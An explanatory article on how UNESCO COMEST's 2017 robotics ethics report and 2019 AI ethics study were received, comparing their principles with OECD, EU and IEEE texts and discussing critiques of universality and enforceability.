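# Reception and criticism of UNESCO COMEST's work on robot and AI ethics

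## What did COMEST publish, and what is it compared with?

The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, usually known by its French acronym, COMEST, is a panel of independent experts that advises UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It has published two texts on intelligent machines: a 2017 report on the ethics of robotics and a 2019 preliminary study on the ethics of artificial intelligence. The study began a process that ended in November 2021, when UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Commentators have written a good deal about the Recommendation, and about AI ethics guidelines in general, but little about COMEST's own texts. They mainly complain that there were already too many lists of principles, that nobody could enforce these ones, and that the writers paid little attention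 to the risks of the most capable AI.

### The commission and its standing

UNESCO created COMEST in 1998, and the commission held its first ordinary session in Oslo the following year. Its task is to formulate ethical principles that give decision-makers "criteria that extend beyond purely economic considerations", a phrase from its mandate quoted in the Norwegian chemist Sydnes's *Ethical Advice across Scientific and Geographic Borders*. Its reports go to UNESCO's General Conference, where member states meet every two years.

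UNESCO's Director-General appoints COMEST's members. In 2016 there were eighteen, from science, law, philosophy, culture and politics, according to *Peter-Paul Verbeek in UNESCO Commission on Ethics*, the University of Twente's announcement that one of its philosophers of technology had been appointed. The president of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against nuclear weapons and war, has a seat by right. All members serve as experts, unlike those of another UNESCO advisory body, the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee, who represent states. COMEST can only advise, and its adoption of a text does not mean that any government has agreed to it.

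### The robotics report

COMEST adopted its Report on Robotics Ethics on 14 September 2017. The idea came from Pugwash, according to *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*, a short notice about the text by British Pugwash. The movement was mainly interested in armed drones and autonomous weapons, but the finished report covers a much wider range of subjects, including transport, health care, education, policing and the home.

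COMEST characterised a modern robot by four features. It is mobile, which lets it work in places built for people, such as hospitals and offices. It is interactive, using sensors to gather information about its surroundings and motors to act on them. It can communicate through a computer interface or by voice. It also has some autonomy, meaning that it can choose its own actions without direct external control.

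Autonomy raises the question of who is responsible for a robot's actions, and COMEST distinguished two kinds of robot in addressing it. A deterministic robot follows a fixed program, so its makers can work out in advance how it will behave. A cognitive robot learns from experience and adjusts its own algorithms, so nobody can fully predict its behaviour, as Alliance VITA, a French campaign group on bioethics, stressed in its summary of the report. If a deterministic robot injures someone, an investigator can trace the act to the program and the people who wrote it. That is much harder with a cognitive robot, because its behaviour also depends on what it has learned since it left the factory.

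COMEST held that neither deterministic nor cognitive robots can take ethical responsibility, even in part, and that it lies with the designer, manufacturer, seller, user and state. It concluded that people should therefore stay "in the loop" and keep some means of control, such as an off switch or a record that lets them trace what the machine did. UNESCO later copied the passage into a working document, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). The passage leaves open how the five parties should share the responsibility.

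The report's ethical framework has seven values: human dignity, autonomy, privacy, "do not harm", responsibility, beneficence and justice. COMEST wrote that dignity belongs only to people, however human an android looks and however far its learning capacity exceeds a person's. The commission's account of autonomy included a person's freedom to refuse a robot's care and people's dependence on one another, which it feared that heavy use of robots could weaken in some societies. It was confident about the benefits of robots in mines, factories and disaster zones, where they can replace people in danger, but much less sure about their benefits in classrooms, hospitals and policing. Justice covered unemployment among workers whom robots displace and the gender stereotypes that engineers may build into their machines.

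Most of the recommendations are practical and fairly modest. According to Altiorem's summary, *Report of COMEST on robotics ethics*, COMEST advised universities and other educators to teach ethics to everyone who will design or make robots. It said developers should introduce new robots openly and on a small scale, and study their effects on people's practices and values before expanding their use. For this it proposed Value Sensitive Design, a method in which designers consider from the start which human values a technology affects and adapt it to them. COMEST also said that states, professional bodies and educators should prepare for job losses, paying most attention to the most vulnerable groups, and that public debate should include the environmental impact of producing robots. Its recommendation on autonomous weapons was much stronger. According to British Pugwash, COMEST called for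 a complete ban on developing and using them.

### The AI study

In August 2018 UNESCO asked COMEST for a preliminary study of AI. An extended working group of the commission wrote the study, which is dated 26 February 2019. The group used a broad working definition of AI as machines that can imitate certain functions of human intelligence, including perception, learning, reasoning, problem solving, language use and creative work.

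The robotics report covers a kind of machine, while the study is organized around UNESCO's areas of responsibility. The group considered questions about education, science, culture, and communication and information the most central. In education, it wanted schools to foster critical thinking and an understanding of AI, and engineers to study ethics. In science, it asked for humans to evaluate decisions based on AI. In culture, it was concerned about diversity and the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to digital technology. In communication, it hoped that AI would strengthen freedom of expression and good journalism, but worried that it would spread disinformation. The group separately addressed peace, the environment, gender equality and Africa, and advised African countries to draw on their own cultures and knowledge when they bring AI into national development.

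Paragraph 107 contains the part that later drafters used most directly, a list of twelve generic principles. COMEST had distilled them from existing international conventions and literature:

1. **Human rights:** people should develop and use AI in accordance with international human rights standards.
2. **Inclusiveness:** AI should avoid bias, allow for diversity and not open a new digital divide.
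3. **Flourishing:** the purpose of developing AI should be a better quality of life.
4. **Autonomy:** humans should have control at all times.
5. **Explainability:** AI systems should be able to provide insight into how they function.
6. **Transparency:** the data that developers use to train AI should be open to view.
7. **Awareness and literacy:** citizens need a basic understanding of algorithms and AI.
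8. **Responsibility:** developers and companies should take ethics into consideration when they develop autonomous systems.
9. **Accountability:** there should be arrangements for deciding who is accountable for AI-driven decisions.
10. **Democracy:** the development and use of AI should follow democratic principles.
11. **Good governance:** governments should report regularly on their use of AI in policing, intelligence and security.
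12. **Sustainability:** the benefits of an AI application should be weighed against the environmental impact of its whole production cycle.

Several of the twelve entries are narrower than their names suggest. Transparency covers only training data, and good governance consists of one duty of disclosure. In its working document, UNESCO also remarked that COMEST departed from the usual meanings of responsibility and accountability, and noted beside the entry on autonomy that human control could sometimes be detrimental. But each entry is only a sentence long, so it would be unfair to treat them as the whole of the group's thinking.

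### The texts of the OECD, the EU and the IEEE

Commentators usually compare COMEST's work with three other documents, all from 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May of that year, and the G20 group of large economies took up the same text. Five principles address "AI actors", the organisations and people that build and run AI systems. The OECD wrote them at greater length than COMEST's twelve. Under transparency and explainability, for example, it asked AI actors to help people understand AI systems in general, tell them when they are dealing with one, and give those harmed by a decision enough information to challenge it. In five further recommendations, it asked governments to invest in research, support shared data and infrastructure, adapt regulation so that developers can test new systems, prepare workers for change and cooperate across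 borders.

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group with 52 members, including engineers, lawyers, philosophers, company staff and representatives of civil society. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the members wanted to avoid writing another list of principles. Their Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI start from the idea that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They then move from four principles to seven requirements, and from those to a list of questions that a developer can work through for a particular system, for which COMEST offered no equivalent.

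The third document, Ethically Aligned Design, came from an initiative of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association. It is written for people who design and develop autonomous systems. Ca' Foscari University of Venice, in a catalogue of AI reports, describes the first edition as combining eight general principles with concrete proposals, such as measures of human well-being and methods for building norms into a machine.

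The five texts compare as follows:

| Text | Issuer | Date | Intended readers | Main principles | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on Robotics Ethics | COMEST | 14 September 2017 | States, professional bodies, educators, robot designers and makers | Human dignity; autonomy; privacy; do not harm; responsibility; beneficence; justice | Expert advice; binds no state |
| Preliminary Study on the Ethics of AI | COMEST extended working group | 26 February 2019 | UNESCO and its member states | Human rights; inclusiveness; flourishing; autonomy; explainability; transparency; awareness and literacy; responsibility; accountability; democracy; good governance; sustainability | Expert advice; binds no state |
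| Ethically Aligned Design, first edition | IEEE initiative | March 2019 | Designers and developers of autonomous systems | Human rights; well-being; data agency; effectiveness; transparency; accountability; awareness of misuse; competence | Voluntary professional guidance |
| Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group of the European Commission | 8 April 2019 | Developers and deployers of AI | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability | Voluntary; existing law applies alongside |
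| OECD AI Principles | OECD | May 2019 | AI actors and governments | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Non-binding recommendation to governments |

The lists overlap heavily, but not completely. The study has no heading for safety or privacy among its twelve. The OECD has a principle on safety, the EU group listed both as requirements, and COMEST itself had included privacy and "do not harm" in 2017. The study is the only one of the five with a separate heading for democracy, which the EU group placed under societal and environmental well-being.

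COMEST's AI study came out before the final versions of all three texts with which commentators compare it, which matters for judging its originality. It preceded Ethically Aligned Design by about a month and the OECD AI Principles by almost three. The working group could have consulted the draft EU guidelines, which the expert group had published on 18 December 2018 for a six-week consultation that drew over 500 comments. The IEEE initiative had also circulated early versions of its text, and the OECD was still preparing its principles. COMEST could therefore borrow from work in progress, but it had no finished international standard to endorse or improve on, and it is wrong to say that the study merely repeated the OECD principles, which came later. COMEST's robotics report came out well over a year before the AI study.

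### From the study to the Recommendation

The study advised UNESCO to prepare a standard-setting instrument on AI. UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019) carried a UNESCO press release of 6 March 2019 announcing that the study would go to the agency's Executive Board in April. UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo relativo a la ética* (2019) records that the Board welcomed it. In November the General Conference, using the study as the technical basis for its discussion, instructed the Director-General to prepare a recommendation. States do not have to ratify a UNESCO recommendation, but the General Conference invites them to apply it.

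The Director-General asked a separate Ad Hoc Expert Group, set up in March 2020, to draft the Recommendation, rather than COMEST. UNESCO gave these experts a table that used COMEST's twelve principles as the baseline and listed matching entries from the OECD, the IEEE and others under each one. The experts were free to rework this material or start afresh. UNESCO also suggested moving three of the twelve (human rights, inclusiveness and sustainability) out of the list and rewording them as foundational values for the other principles. By the time UNESCO (2020) sent a revised draft to its member states that September, the public consultation had brought in more than 50,000 comments. Government representatives then negotiated the final wording in 2021. Readers therefore have to check whether a clause of the Recommendation was in the 2019 study before crediting or blaming COMEST for it.

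## Did COMEST add anything to a crowded field of principles?

When COMEST finished its AI study, companies, governments and professional bodies had already issued dozens of lists of AI principles. Critics of this "principle proliferation" complain that each new list largely repeats the others, while small differences in wording let a company or government choose the version it can most easily meet. The complaint fits the AI study much better than the robotics report, which came earlier and had few counterparts among official advisory texts.

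### What reviewers made of the two texts

The most detailed review of the robotics report came from SIENNA, an EU-funded project that surveyed existing ethics codes for AI and robotics because it planned to write its own. *Survey of REC approaches and codes for Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* (Tambornino, Lanzerath and colleagues, 2018) identifies seven key documents from international advisory and ethics groups. Four came from the European Data Protection Supervisor, two from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, and one from COMEST, the only global body of the three.

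That distinction depends partly on their method. They searched only in English, read the first 25 results of each Google search, and put international texts such as the IEEE's code of ethics into a separate class of professional codes. COMEST was the only one of its kind among official advisers, but there were many others in the wider field.

The reviewers listed the report's audience as "undefined", adding that COMEST mentions scientists, engineers, policy makers and ethicists. This seems fair, because individual recommendations have clear addressees but it is hard to say who the report as a whole is for. The reviewers also judged it useful for SIENNA's own codes, because its values could help people set consistent rules at every level, from engineers' codes of conduct to international conventions. That isn't very high praise, since they said the same of 13 of the 15 professional codes they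 analysed, including one for humanitarian drone flights.

The reviewers' forms, which recorded how each document defined AI or robotics, contain better evidence of the report's value. For COMEST, the reviewers copied out its four features of a modern robot, but they had no definition to enter for 13 of the 15 professional codes. Anyone writing about robot ethics in 2018 could therefore take a working definition from COMEST.

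Later reviewers paid COMEST less attention. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. They included COMEST's robotics report but not its AI study, although their collection has two later documents, the EU guidelines and the first edition of Ethically Aligned Design.

Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues (2020) gave COMEST a single bullet point in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Parliament. They listed the robotics report among several United Nations initiatives, described its contents in one neutral sentence and did not mention COMEST's AI study alongside it. They recognised two major international frameworks for governing AI, those of the EU and the OECD, and examined only these for gaps.

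Some of the gaps they found were in subjects that COMEST had already taken up. The OECD wanted AI to benefit the planet but, as Bird and colleagues pointed out, did not suggest how. COMEST's sustainability principle at least contained a test, weighing benefits against environmental impact. The OECD also mentioned democracy only briefly, while COMEST gave it a principle of its own. COMEST therefore had something to add to the OECD's text, but it had very little to add to the EU guidelines. The EU's experts told developers to assess energy and resource use throughout the supply chain, covered threats to democratic processes, and also considered the loss of social skills.

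### The complaint about too many lists

People who were writing principles shared the worry. On 10 April 2019, six weeks after the date of the AI study, UNESCO brought several of them together in Geneva for a discussion at a UN conference on the information society. According to the transcript, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), UNESCO's moderator opened by saying that no global ethical framework for AI existed. But Amandeep Singh Gill, who ran the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, counted more than 100 initiatives and complained that people "seem to be discovering principles for the first time". Peter-Paul Verbeek, speaking for COMEST, conceded that many organisations were writing principles and that "they all look the same".

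Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 88% appeared after 2016, and more than a third came from issuers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Five principles (transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy) each appeared in more than half of the documents, but none appeared in all 84.

A defender of COMEST could welcome this repetition. If bodies with different members keep arriving at the same principles, governments should find it easier to agree on them. Karine Perset of the OECD made a related point in Geneva, describing the main challenge as getting everyone to move together towards a common understanding. But much of the agreement that Jobin and colleagues found was only verbal. The documents differed over what a principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On transparency, some called for developers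 to disclose source code, while others wanted information about the use of data, the limitations of a system or investments in AI. Another list does nothing to settle such differences unless it specifies which version of each principle it adopts.

COMEST applied its principle of transparency to training data. The study's one-sentence entry gives no reason for this choice, but Verbeek gave one at the WSIS Forum. He said that bias often enters a system through the data, citing an Amazon recruitment algorithm that had learned from the profiles of people who had succeeded there. Publishing the code of such a system would not reveal the problem. COMEST's principle of explainability is much vaguer because, unlike the OECD, COMEST did not specify who should receive the explanation or what they should be able to do with it.

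COMEST anticipated this objection. In the closing part of the study (paragraphs 100 to 103), it warned of "competition between ethical frameworks" and offered to complement the OECD's work. UNESCO would concentrate on "aspects that are generally neglected such as culture, education, science and communication". *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu* (van Norren, 2020), the most detailed critique of the study, quotes this line.

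This was a sensible division of labour. The OECD had included UNESCO in the expert group that prepared its principles, so each organisation knew what the other was doing, and Perset said the OECD's text was as much about economic growth and well-being as about risk. COMEST's chapters keep to the division. They cover, for example, the future of small languages in an age of machine translation and what expertise means when algorithms also have it.

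COMEST's twelve principles added little to the field. Awareness and literacy belongs to education, and inclusiveness mentions diversity, but no principle addresses languages, the arts, scientific research or journalism. Most of the principles cover subjects that the OECD, the EU group and the IEEE were addressing at the same time. COMEST became best known for this list, its least distinctive work, because later drafters used it more directly than anything else in the study.

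### The twelve principles beside everyone else's

The table below sorts COMEST's AI principles and the seven values of its robotics report into the categories that Jobin and colleagues used, so that readers can check how ordinary COMEST's list was. Two placements are loose. "Good governance" is under transparency because it consists of a duty to disclose, and "awareness and literacy" is under freedom because COMEST's stated purpose was to empower citizens.

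| Category | Documents featuring it, out of 84 | AI study, 2019 | Robotics report, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability; transparency; good governance | None |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Inclusiveness | Justice |
| Non-maleficence, including safety | 60 | None | Do not harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Responsibility; accountability | Responsibility |
| Privacy | 47 | None | Privacy |
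| Beneficence | 41 | Flourishing | Beneficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Autonomy; awareness and literacy | Autonomy |
| Trust | 28 | None | None |
| Sustainability | 14 | Sustainability | None |
| Dignity | 13 | None | Human dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | None | None |

Ten of COMEST's twelve AI principles fit into the eleven categories, but human rights and democracy have no category of their own. The twelve cover six of the categories, including sustainability, which only one document in six featured. They omit non-maleficence and privacy, two of the five most common categories. This omission looks even odder given that safety, privacy, and health and well-being came up most often in the 15 professional codes the SIENNA reviewers examined.

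The comparison is slightly unfair to COMEST, because Jobin and colleagues counted a principle if it appeared anywhere in a document, while the table uses only COMEST's lists. It still shows what the commission dropped after 2017. Together, the two lists cover every category except trust and solidarity.

COMEST's first principle, human rights, partly fills this gap. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects privacy and starts from human dignity, so anyone who follows the principle has to respect both. The OECD similarly included privacy among the human-centred values under a broader principle. The lack of a separate privacy principle therefore doesn't show that COMEST thought privacy unimportant.

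Safety is harder to derive from human rights. The Declaration protects life and the security of the person, which would cover a machine that injures people, but it gives engineers no guidance on how reliable a system should be or how well it should withstand an attack.

Van Norren is more generous to COMEST. In a table comparing the frameworks, she pairs the OECD's and the EU's safety principles with COMEST's responsibility principle, and the EU's privacy requirement with COMEST's good governance principle. Neither pairing fits well. COMEST's responsibility principle does not mention safety, and its good governance principle concerns only what governments disclose, so a company that mishandled its customers' data would break neither.

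### Whose principles are they?

Van Norren's main criticism questions whether COMEST's principles are as universal as they look. She is a researcher at Leiden University who coordinated UNESCO affairs in the Netherlands from 2016 to 2020. She compares the principles with Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". In Ubuntu, people acquire moral personhood by fulfilling their role in a community, which includes ancestors and future generations. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* (van Norren, 2022), the published version of her paper, argues that the experts relied largely on Western "universal" principles and on OECD and EU precedent.

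She overstates how much COMEST drew on the OECD. In the working paper she writes that COMEST's principles closely follow the OECD's earlier guidelines, but those guidelines came out after COMEST's study. The similarity may well come from contact between the two groups while both were drafting. She also credits COMEST with adding flourishing, literacy and the use of AI in public governance. Literacy and governance are fair examples, but flourishing is less convincing because her own table lists it beside the OECD's principle on well-being.

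Her case about Western individualism rests on a reading of the separate principles:

- **Human rights, sustainability and good governance** are Western terms, in her view. Africans would sooner speak of human relations, of ancestors and future generations, and of keeping or restoring harmony among them. She recalls that developing countries objected to the language of governance and the rule of law when the UN negotiated its Sustainable Development Goals.
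- **Autonomy** means human control, which she takes to be the control of individuals. COMEST did not consider the autonomy of a group, such as a community's right to decide what AI is for.
- **Flourishing** suits Ubuntu, but COMEST did not make clear whether it meant the quality of life of individuals or of society as a whole.
- **Responsibility** applies only to developers and companies, and leaves out who benefits from AI and where the profits go.
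- **Transparency** should be owed to the entire group.
- **Democracy** can mean electing representatives, which she sees as the Western emphasis, or taking part in discussion until people reach consensus, which she says has priority in Africa.

The point about responsibility is the strongest, and readers can agree with it without accepting Ubuntu. A developer could satisfy COMEST's principle while all the gains went to a few shareholders abroad. Her treatment of inclusiveness is weaker. She says that it resonates with Ubuntu, then calls it a Western term because Ubuntu is inclusive by nature and doesn't need it. The charge of individualism is also harder to sustain because COMEST's list omits privacy, where she sees the sharpest contrast between Ubuntu and individual rights.

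Verbeek would have disputed the charge. At the WSIS Forum, more than a year before van Norren's paper, he said that COMEST's main contribution was to widen the discussion from the individual to the community. He described autonomy as "relational", meaning that people cannot free themselves entirely from AI's influence but can learn to recognise and question it. He also said that democracy meant more than voting and had to leave room for people as members of a community. But little of this reached the twelve principles, where the entry on autonomy only requires human control at all times. COMEST came closer to Verbeek's description in its robotics report, where it counted people's dependence on one another as part of autonomy.

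COMEST's chapters also address van Norren's criticisms better than its list of principles does. She objects to robots caring for old people or small children because care creates a bond between people, and she notes that COMEST had warned of a "general dehumanization of human relationships". She also draws on COMEST's discussion of machine translation to argue that African concepts lose their meaning once programmers put them into English and then into formal languages. The section on Africa addresses her criticisms less well, because COMEST treats African values there as a matter for African policy, whereas she wants them to shape the principles that apply to everyone.

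Some evidence suggests that Verbeek took the criticism seriously. The conference where van Norren presented the paper listed it as joint work by van Norren and Verbeek, titled *The ethics of AI and Ubuntu*, and noted that Verbeek had chaired the drafting of the AI study. But the working paper and the 2022 article name only van Norren, and the draft still has a marginal comment in Dutch asking for Verbeek's input. This doesn't show that Verbeek agreed with her about any particular principle.

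Replacing human rights with Ubuntu as a basis for international rules would also be difficult, because philosophers who use Ubuntu disagree about basic questions and drafters would have to choose between their views. Van Norren holds that a machine cannot be a person because it lacks *ntu*, the life force that connects living things. Yet she cites the philosopher Wareham, who argued in 2020 that an African account of personhood could include AI, because a machine might take part in relationships of identity and solidarity.

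Privacy raises a more practical problem. Van Norren says that Ubuntu favours openness towards members of the group over individual privacy, and in 2022 she added that it calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy. Protecting group privacy could help a community against a foreign company, but it offers much less to a dissenter whose own community, or a government claiming to speak for it, wants access to all their information. As a remedy, she proposes combining general rules with AI systems that learn ethics from different cultures, but this does not settle who would decide what the systems should learn.

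None of this answers her complaint about who takes part. Jobin and colleagues found no guidelines issued independently by an African or South American country; those regions were represented only through international organisations. UNESCO could offer them a place in the negotiations that the OECD and the EU could not, so van Norren considered its consultation of paramount importance. But she doubted that it would reach African philosophers or sages, because many of the Africans UNESCO was likely to consult had a Western-style education.

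## Could anyone be held to what COMEST proposed?

COMEST advises UNESCO, which can only recommend policies to governments, and neither body can give orders to a company. A developer that ignores every principle in COMEST's study faces a penalty only where a government has turned those principles into law or written them into a contract. A wider consultation might have produced different principles, but it would not have given anyone the power to enforce them.

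Critics object to soft law, the legal term for standards that no court or regulator enforces, for different reasons. Some complain that a state or company can break the principles without punishment. Others don't insist on punishment, but point out that nobody even checks who follows the principles. A more suspicious group thinks governments and companies promote ethics to delay legislation. Hardly any of these critics were writing about COMEST. Most were criticizing the EU's expert group or AI ethics guidelines in general, and some of their complaints apply to COMEST's work better than others.

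### COMEST's case for a Recommendation

In paragraphs 101 to 104 of its AI study, COMEST compared two instruments that UNESCO could adopt. It feared that a Declaration would lead to abstract principles that bound nobody. It preferred a Recommendation because member states have to report what they have done to implement one.

Neither a Recommendation nor a Declaration binds states, but a Recommendation gives them procedural duties that a Declaration doesn't. Recommendations fall under the same article of UNESCO's constitution as conventions, and UNESCO cited that article when it put the proposal to its General Conference. Each government must submit the text to the national authorities that could act on it, such as a parliament, within a year of the vote, and must later report to UNESCO on the result. But a government can meet these duties by reporting that it has done nothing, so COMEST could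 only partly answer the complaint about monitoring and couldn't answer the one about punishment.

The Recommendation that member states adopted in 2021 leaves most of the monitoring to the states themselves, and suggests that they consider setting up an ethics commission or an observatory. It also mentions companies. For example, developers from countries with ethical standards should keep to them when they export AI to countries without any, but nobody is responsible for checking whether they do.

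A convention would have bound every state that ratified it, but probably far fewer states would have joined than the 193 that supported UNESCO's non-binding text from the start. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI in 2024. By September 2026 it had around 19 signatories plus the EU, according to the Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a register of AI policy documents. The treaty's duties fall mainly on the public sector.

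### The same complaints about the EU's experts

The EU guidelines drew much harsher criticism on this point than COMEST's texts did. The lawyer Molavi Vasse’i (2019), in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, argued that ethics guidelines are mostly too vague and have no effect until companies choose to adopt them. She cited an inventory of 83 documents, of which only three mentioned any oversight or quality control. Only 21 of the documents were voluntary commitments, quality seals or something similar. Three out of 21 is still a poor result, but counting all 83 is a little unfair because most of the others, like COMEST's texts, offered principles or advice and had no commitments of their own to supervise.

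She also cited a 2018 experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a set of ethical decisions to make. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's professional code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. This result is worrying for the IEEE, which also wrote for engineers, but less relevant to COMEST's AI study, which was written for governments.

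She mainly objected that the guidelines delayed enforcement of the law. Companies already had to obey laws on human rights, data protection and discrimination. She argued that they might take those duties less seriously after seeing some of them repeated in an explicitly non-binding document. She would have preferred the Commission to start from human rights law, which has established methods for settling conflicts between rights. COMEST made human rights its first principle, but its list also lacks a method for settling conflicts.

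Molavi Vasse'i partly blamed the expert group's membership. Companies supplied 23 of the 52 experts, and she put industry's share at half when industry associations were included. Fewer than ten members represented consumers or human rights. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked with a colleague from the online retailer Zalando on "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed. Their list included autonomous weapons, citizen scoring and automatic identification by face recognition. By Metzinger's account, industry members pressed to have the term removed, and the published guidelines refer only to "critical concerns". He called the result "ethics washing".

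COMEST is less open to this charge because its members came mainly from outside industry, but it didn't draw firm red lines either. Its robotics report strongly recommended that people keep control over weapon systems and the use of force, which is weaker than the complete ban that British Pugwash reported. Its twelve AI principles contain no outright prohibitions.

In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, Veale (2020) examined the advice on policy and investment that the EU group published two months after its ethics guidelines. He criticised how the group framed the issues and whose expertise it represented, and thought it had failed to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the digital economy. The last criticism also applies to COMEST, since none of its twelve principles concerns the market power of the companies that own the data and the computers, although the Recommendation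 later asked states to prevent the abuse of dominant positions.

### What became of the other texts

The critics of the EU guidelines soon got much of what they wanted. The Commission proposed an AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024. Its preamble refers to the expert group's guidelines. The Act bans several practices that Metzinger had wanted prohibited, including some forms of social scoring, though it exempts military AI.

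The Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Hariri Foundation. Molavi Vasse'i had feared such a delay, but legislators caused this one, several years after the ethics guidelines.

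The OECD kept its principles voluntary and relies on governments comparing themselves with one another. The Hariri Foundation considers the new OECD.AI Index the first instrument to measure whether countries carry out the principles as well as endorse them. The index covers research, investment, innovation, talent, adoption and policy, according to the OECD (2026). A country with a large AI industry could do well on most of these, whatever its record on fairness or transparency. The OECD also hosts a framework in which AI developers report on how they manage risks. This gives it a direct channel to companies, but nobody verifies their reports.

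In 2021 the IEEE published IEEE 7000, a standard that sets out how a design team can identify the values of the people a product will affect and turn those values into requirements. The association also certifies AI systems against criteria such as transparency and accountability. IEEE standards are voluntary, but a customer can write one into a contract. An assessor can then check the product against the standard, which isn't possible with COMEST's one-sentence principles because they are too general.

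### The case for UNESCO's approach

UNESCO's officials largely agreed with the critics about voluntary rules for companies. Gabriela Ramos, then head of its social and human sciences sector, wrote in UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) that self-regulation was "insufficient" and that the world needed capable governments. She thought the Recommendation should help those governments write and enforce their own rules. In a statement reposted by Beijing Normal University (2021), Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General, said that states were responsible for applying the Recommendation and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly.

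Supporters also stress that all 193 member states adopted the text. This matters most for countries that other organisations left out. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) observe that the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also report that critics of copying EU law cite differences in enforcement capacity. A government without a competent regulator would struggle to enforce a binding treaty, so helping it build a regulator may do more good than threatening sanctions.

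Unanimous adoption is weaker evidence of commitment than it sounds. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) records that 102 member states, just over half of the total, attended the negotiations. States can also vote more easily for a text that carries no penalties.

UNESCO built two tools to turn the Recommendation into national policy. An independent consultant or research organisation uses one of them, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, to assess a country, with support from a team drawn from UNESCO, the government, universities, civil society and business. They work through questions about law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, while others require judgement. The assessors ask, for example, whether a national AI strategy has a budget, whether anyone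 has evaluated the effects of a binding AI law, and whether the government tells people when an AI system makes decisions about their public services. The country then receives a report and a plan for improving its institutions. Participation is voluntary, and UNESCO does not rank countries.

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) sets out the other tool, which is for assessing a single AI system. UNESCO designed it mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies. Suppose a city wants software that flags suspicious benefit claims. Its officials first describe the system and justify using AI at all. They should not proceed if the system would be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out. They then go through the principles, recording for each one the existing safeguards and the good or harm the system might do. They can send questions they cannot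 answer to the companies bidding for the work, use the replies to choose a bidder, and put requirements into the contract. They should repeat the assessment at regular intervals once the software is in use.

Putting these questions in tenders is the most promising answer to the complaint that UNESCO cannot reach companies. Suppliers that might ignore a principle have to answer the questions if they want the contract. But the method depends on what suppliers know, and a small firm that builds its product on another company's model may know little about how that company trained it. UNESCO encourages governments to publish completed assessments but does not require it, so outsiders may never be able to check the answers.

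Supporters can also point to the Santiago Declaration, which ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted in Chile in October 2023. They used the Recommendation as a guide and began work on a regional council for AI. Further meetings followed in Montevideo and Santo Domingo. The declaration shows that governments found UNESCO's text useful for cooperating with their neighbours, but it is also soft law.

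Soft law should arguably also be put right before anyone makes it binding. In a 2020 study for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena warned that legislators could copy the gaps in voluntary guidelines into mandatory rules. They found that nearly half of the documents they reviewed did not explicitly call for the protection of human rights, and that sustainability was among the neglected subjects. COMEST had included both, so a legislator who started from its list would at least avoid those two gaps.

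### What the assessments have changed

By November 2025, governments in more than 70 countries had started or finished the readiness assessment, according to UNESCO (2025). Findings are public for at least fourteen countries, including Chile, Kenya, Senegal and Bangladesh. UNDP, the UN's development agency, published Bangladesh's report that month. *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* (Digital Watch, 2026) says India's report followed at the country's AI summit in 2026, after consultations with more than 600 people from government, universities, business and civil society. Use of the impact assessment is much less documented. The European Commission is funding a project to pilot both tools in 18 countries.

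Outside donors pay for much of this work. The projects that UNESCO lists under the McGovern Foundation, the Japanese government and the European Commission cover 57 countries in total, if none is counted twice. The programme is therefore vulnerable if a few donors change their minds.

The findings are useful, but they seldom concern a breach of ethical principles. UNESCO reports that ministries in Chile had trouble sharing data, that only 15% of South Africans had basic computing skills, and that 17% of people in rural Kenya had internet access, compared with 44% in the cities. In Senegal, farming and environmental models trained on data from French-speaking urban areas worked badly in the countryside. This is a clear case of the exclusion COMEST warned about when discussing inclusiveness. But the remedy is better data and more trained people, and it is hard to see who should be punished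 when these are lacking.

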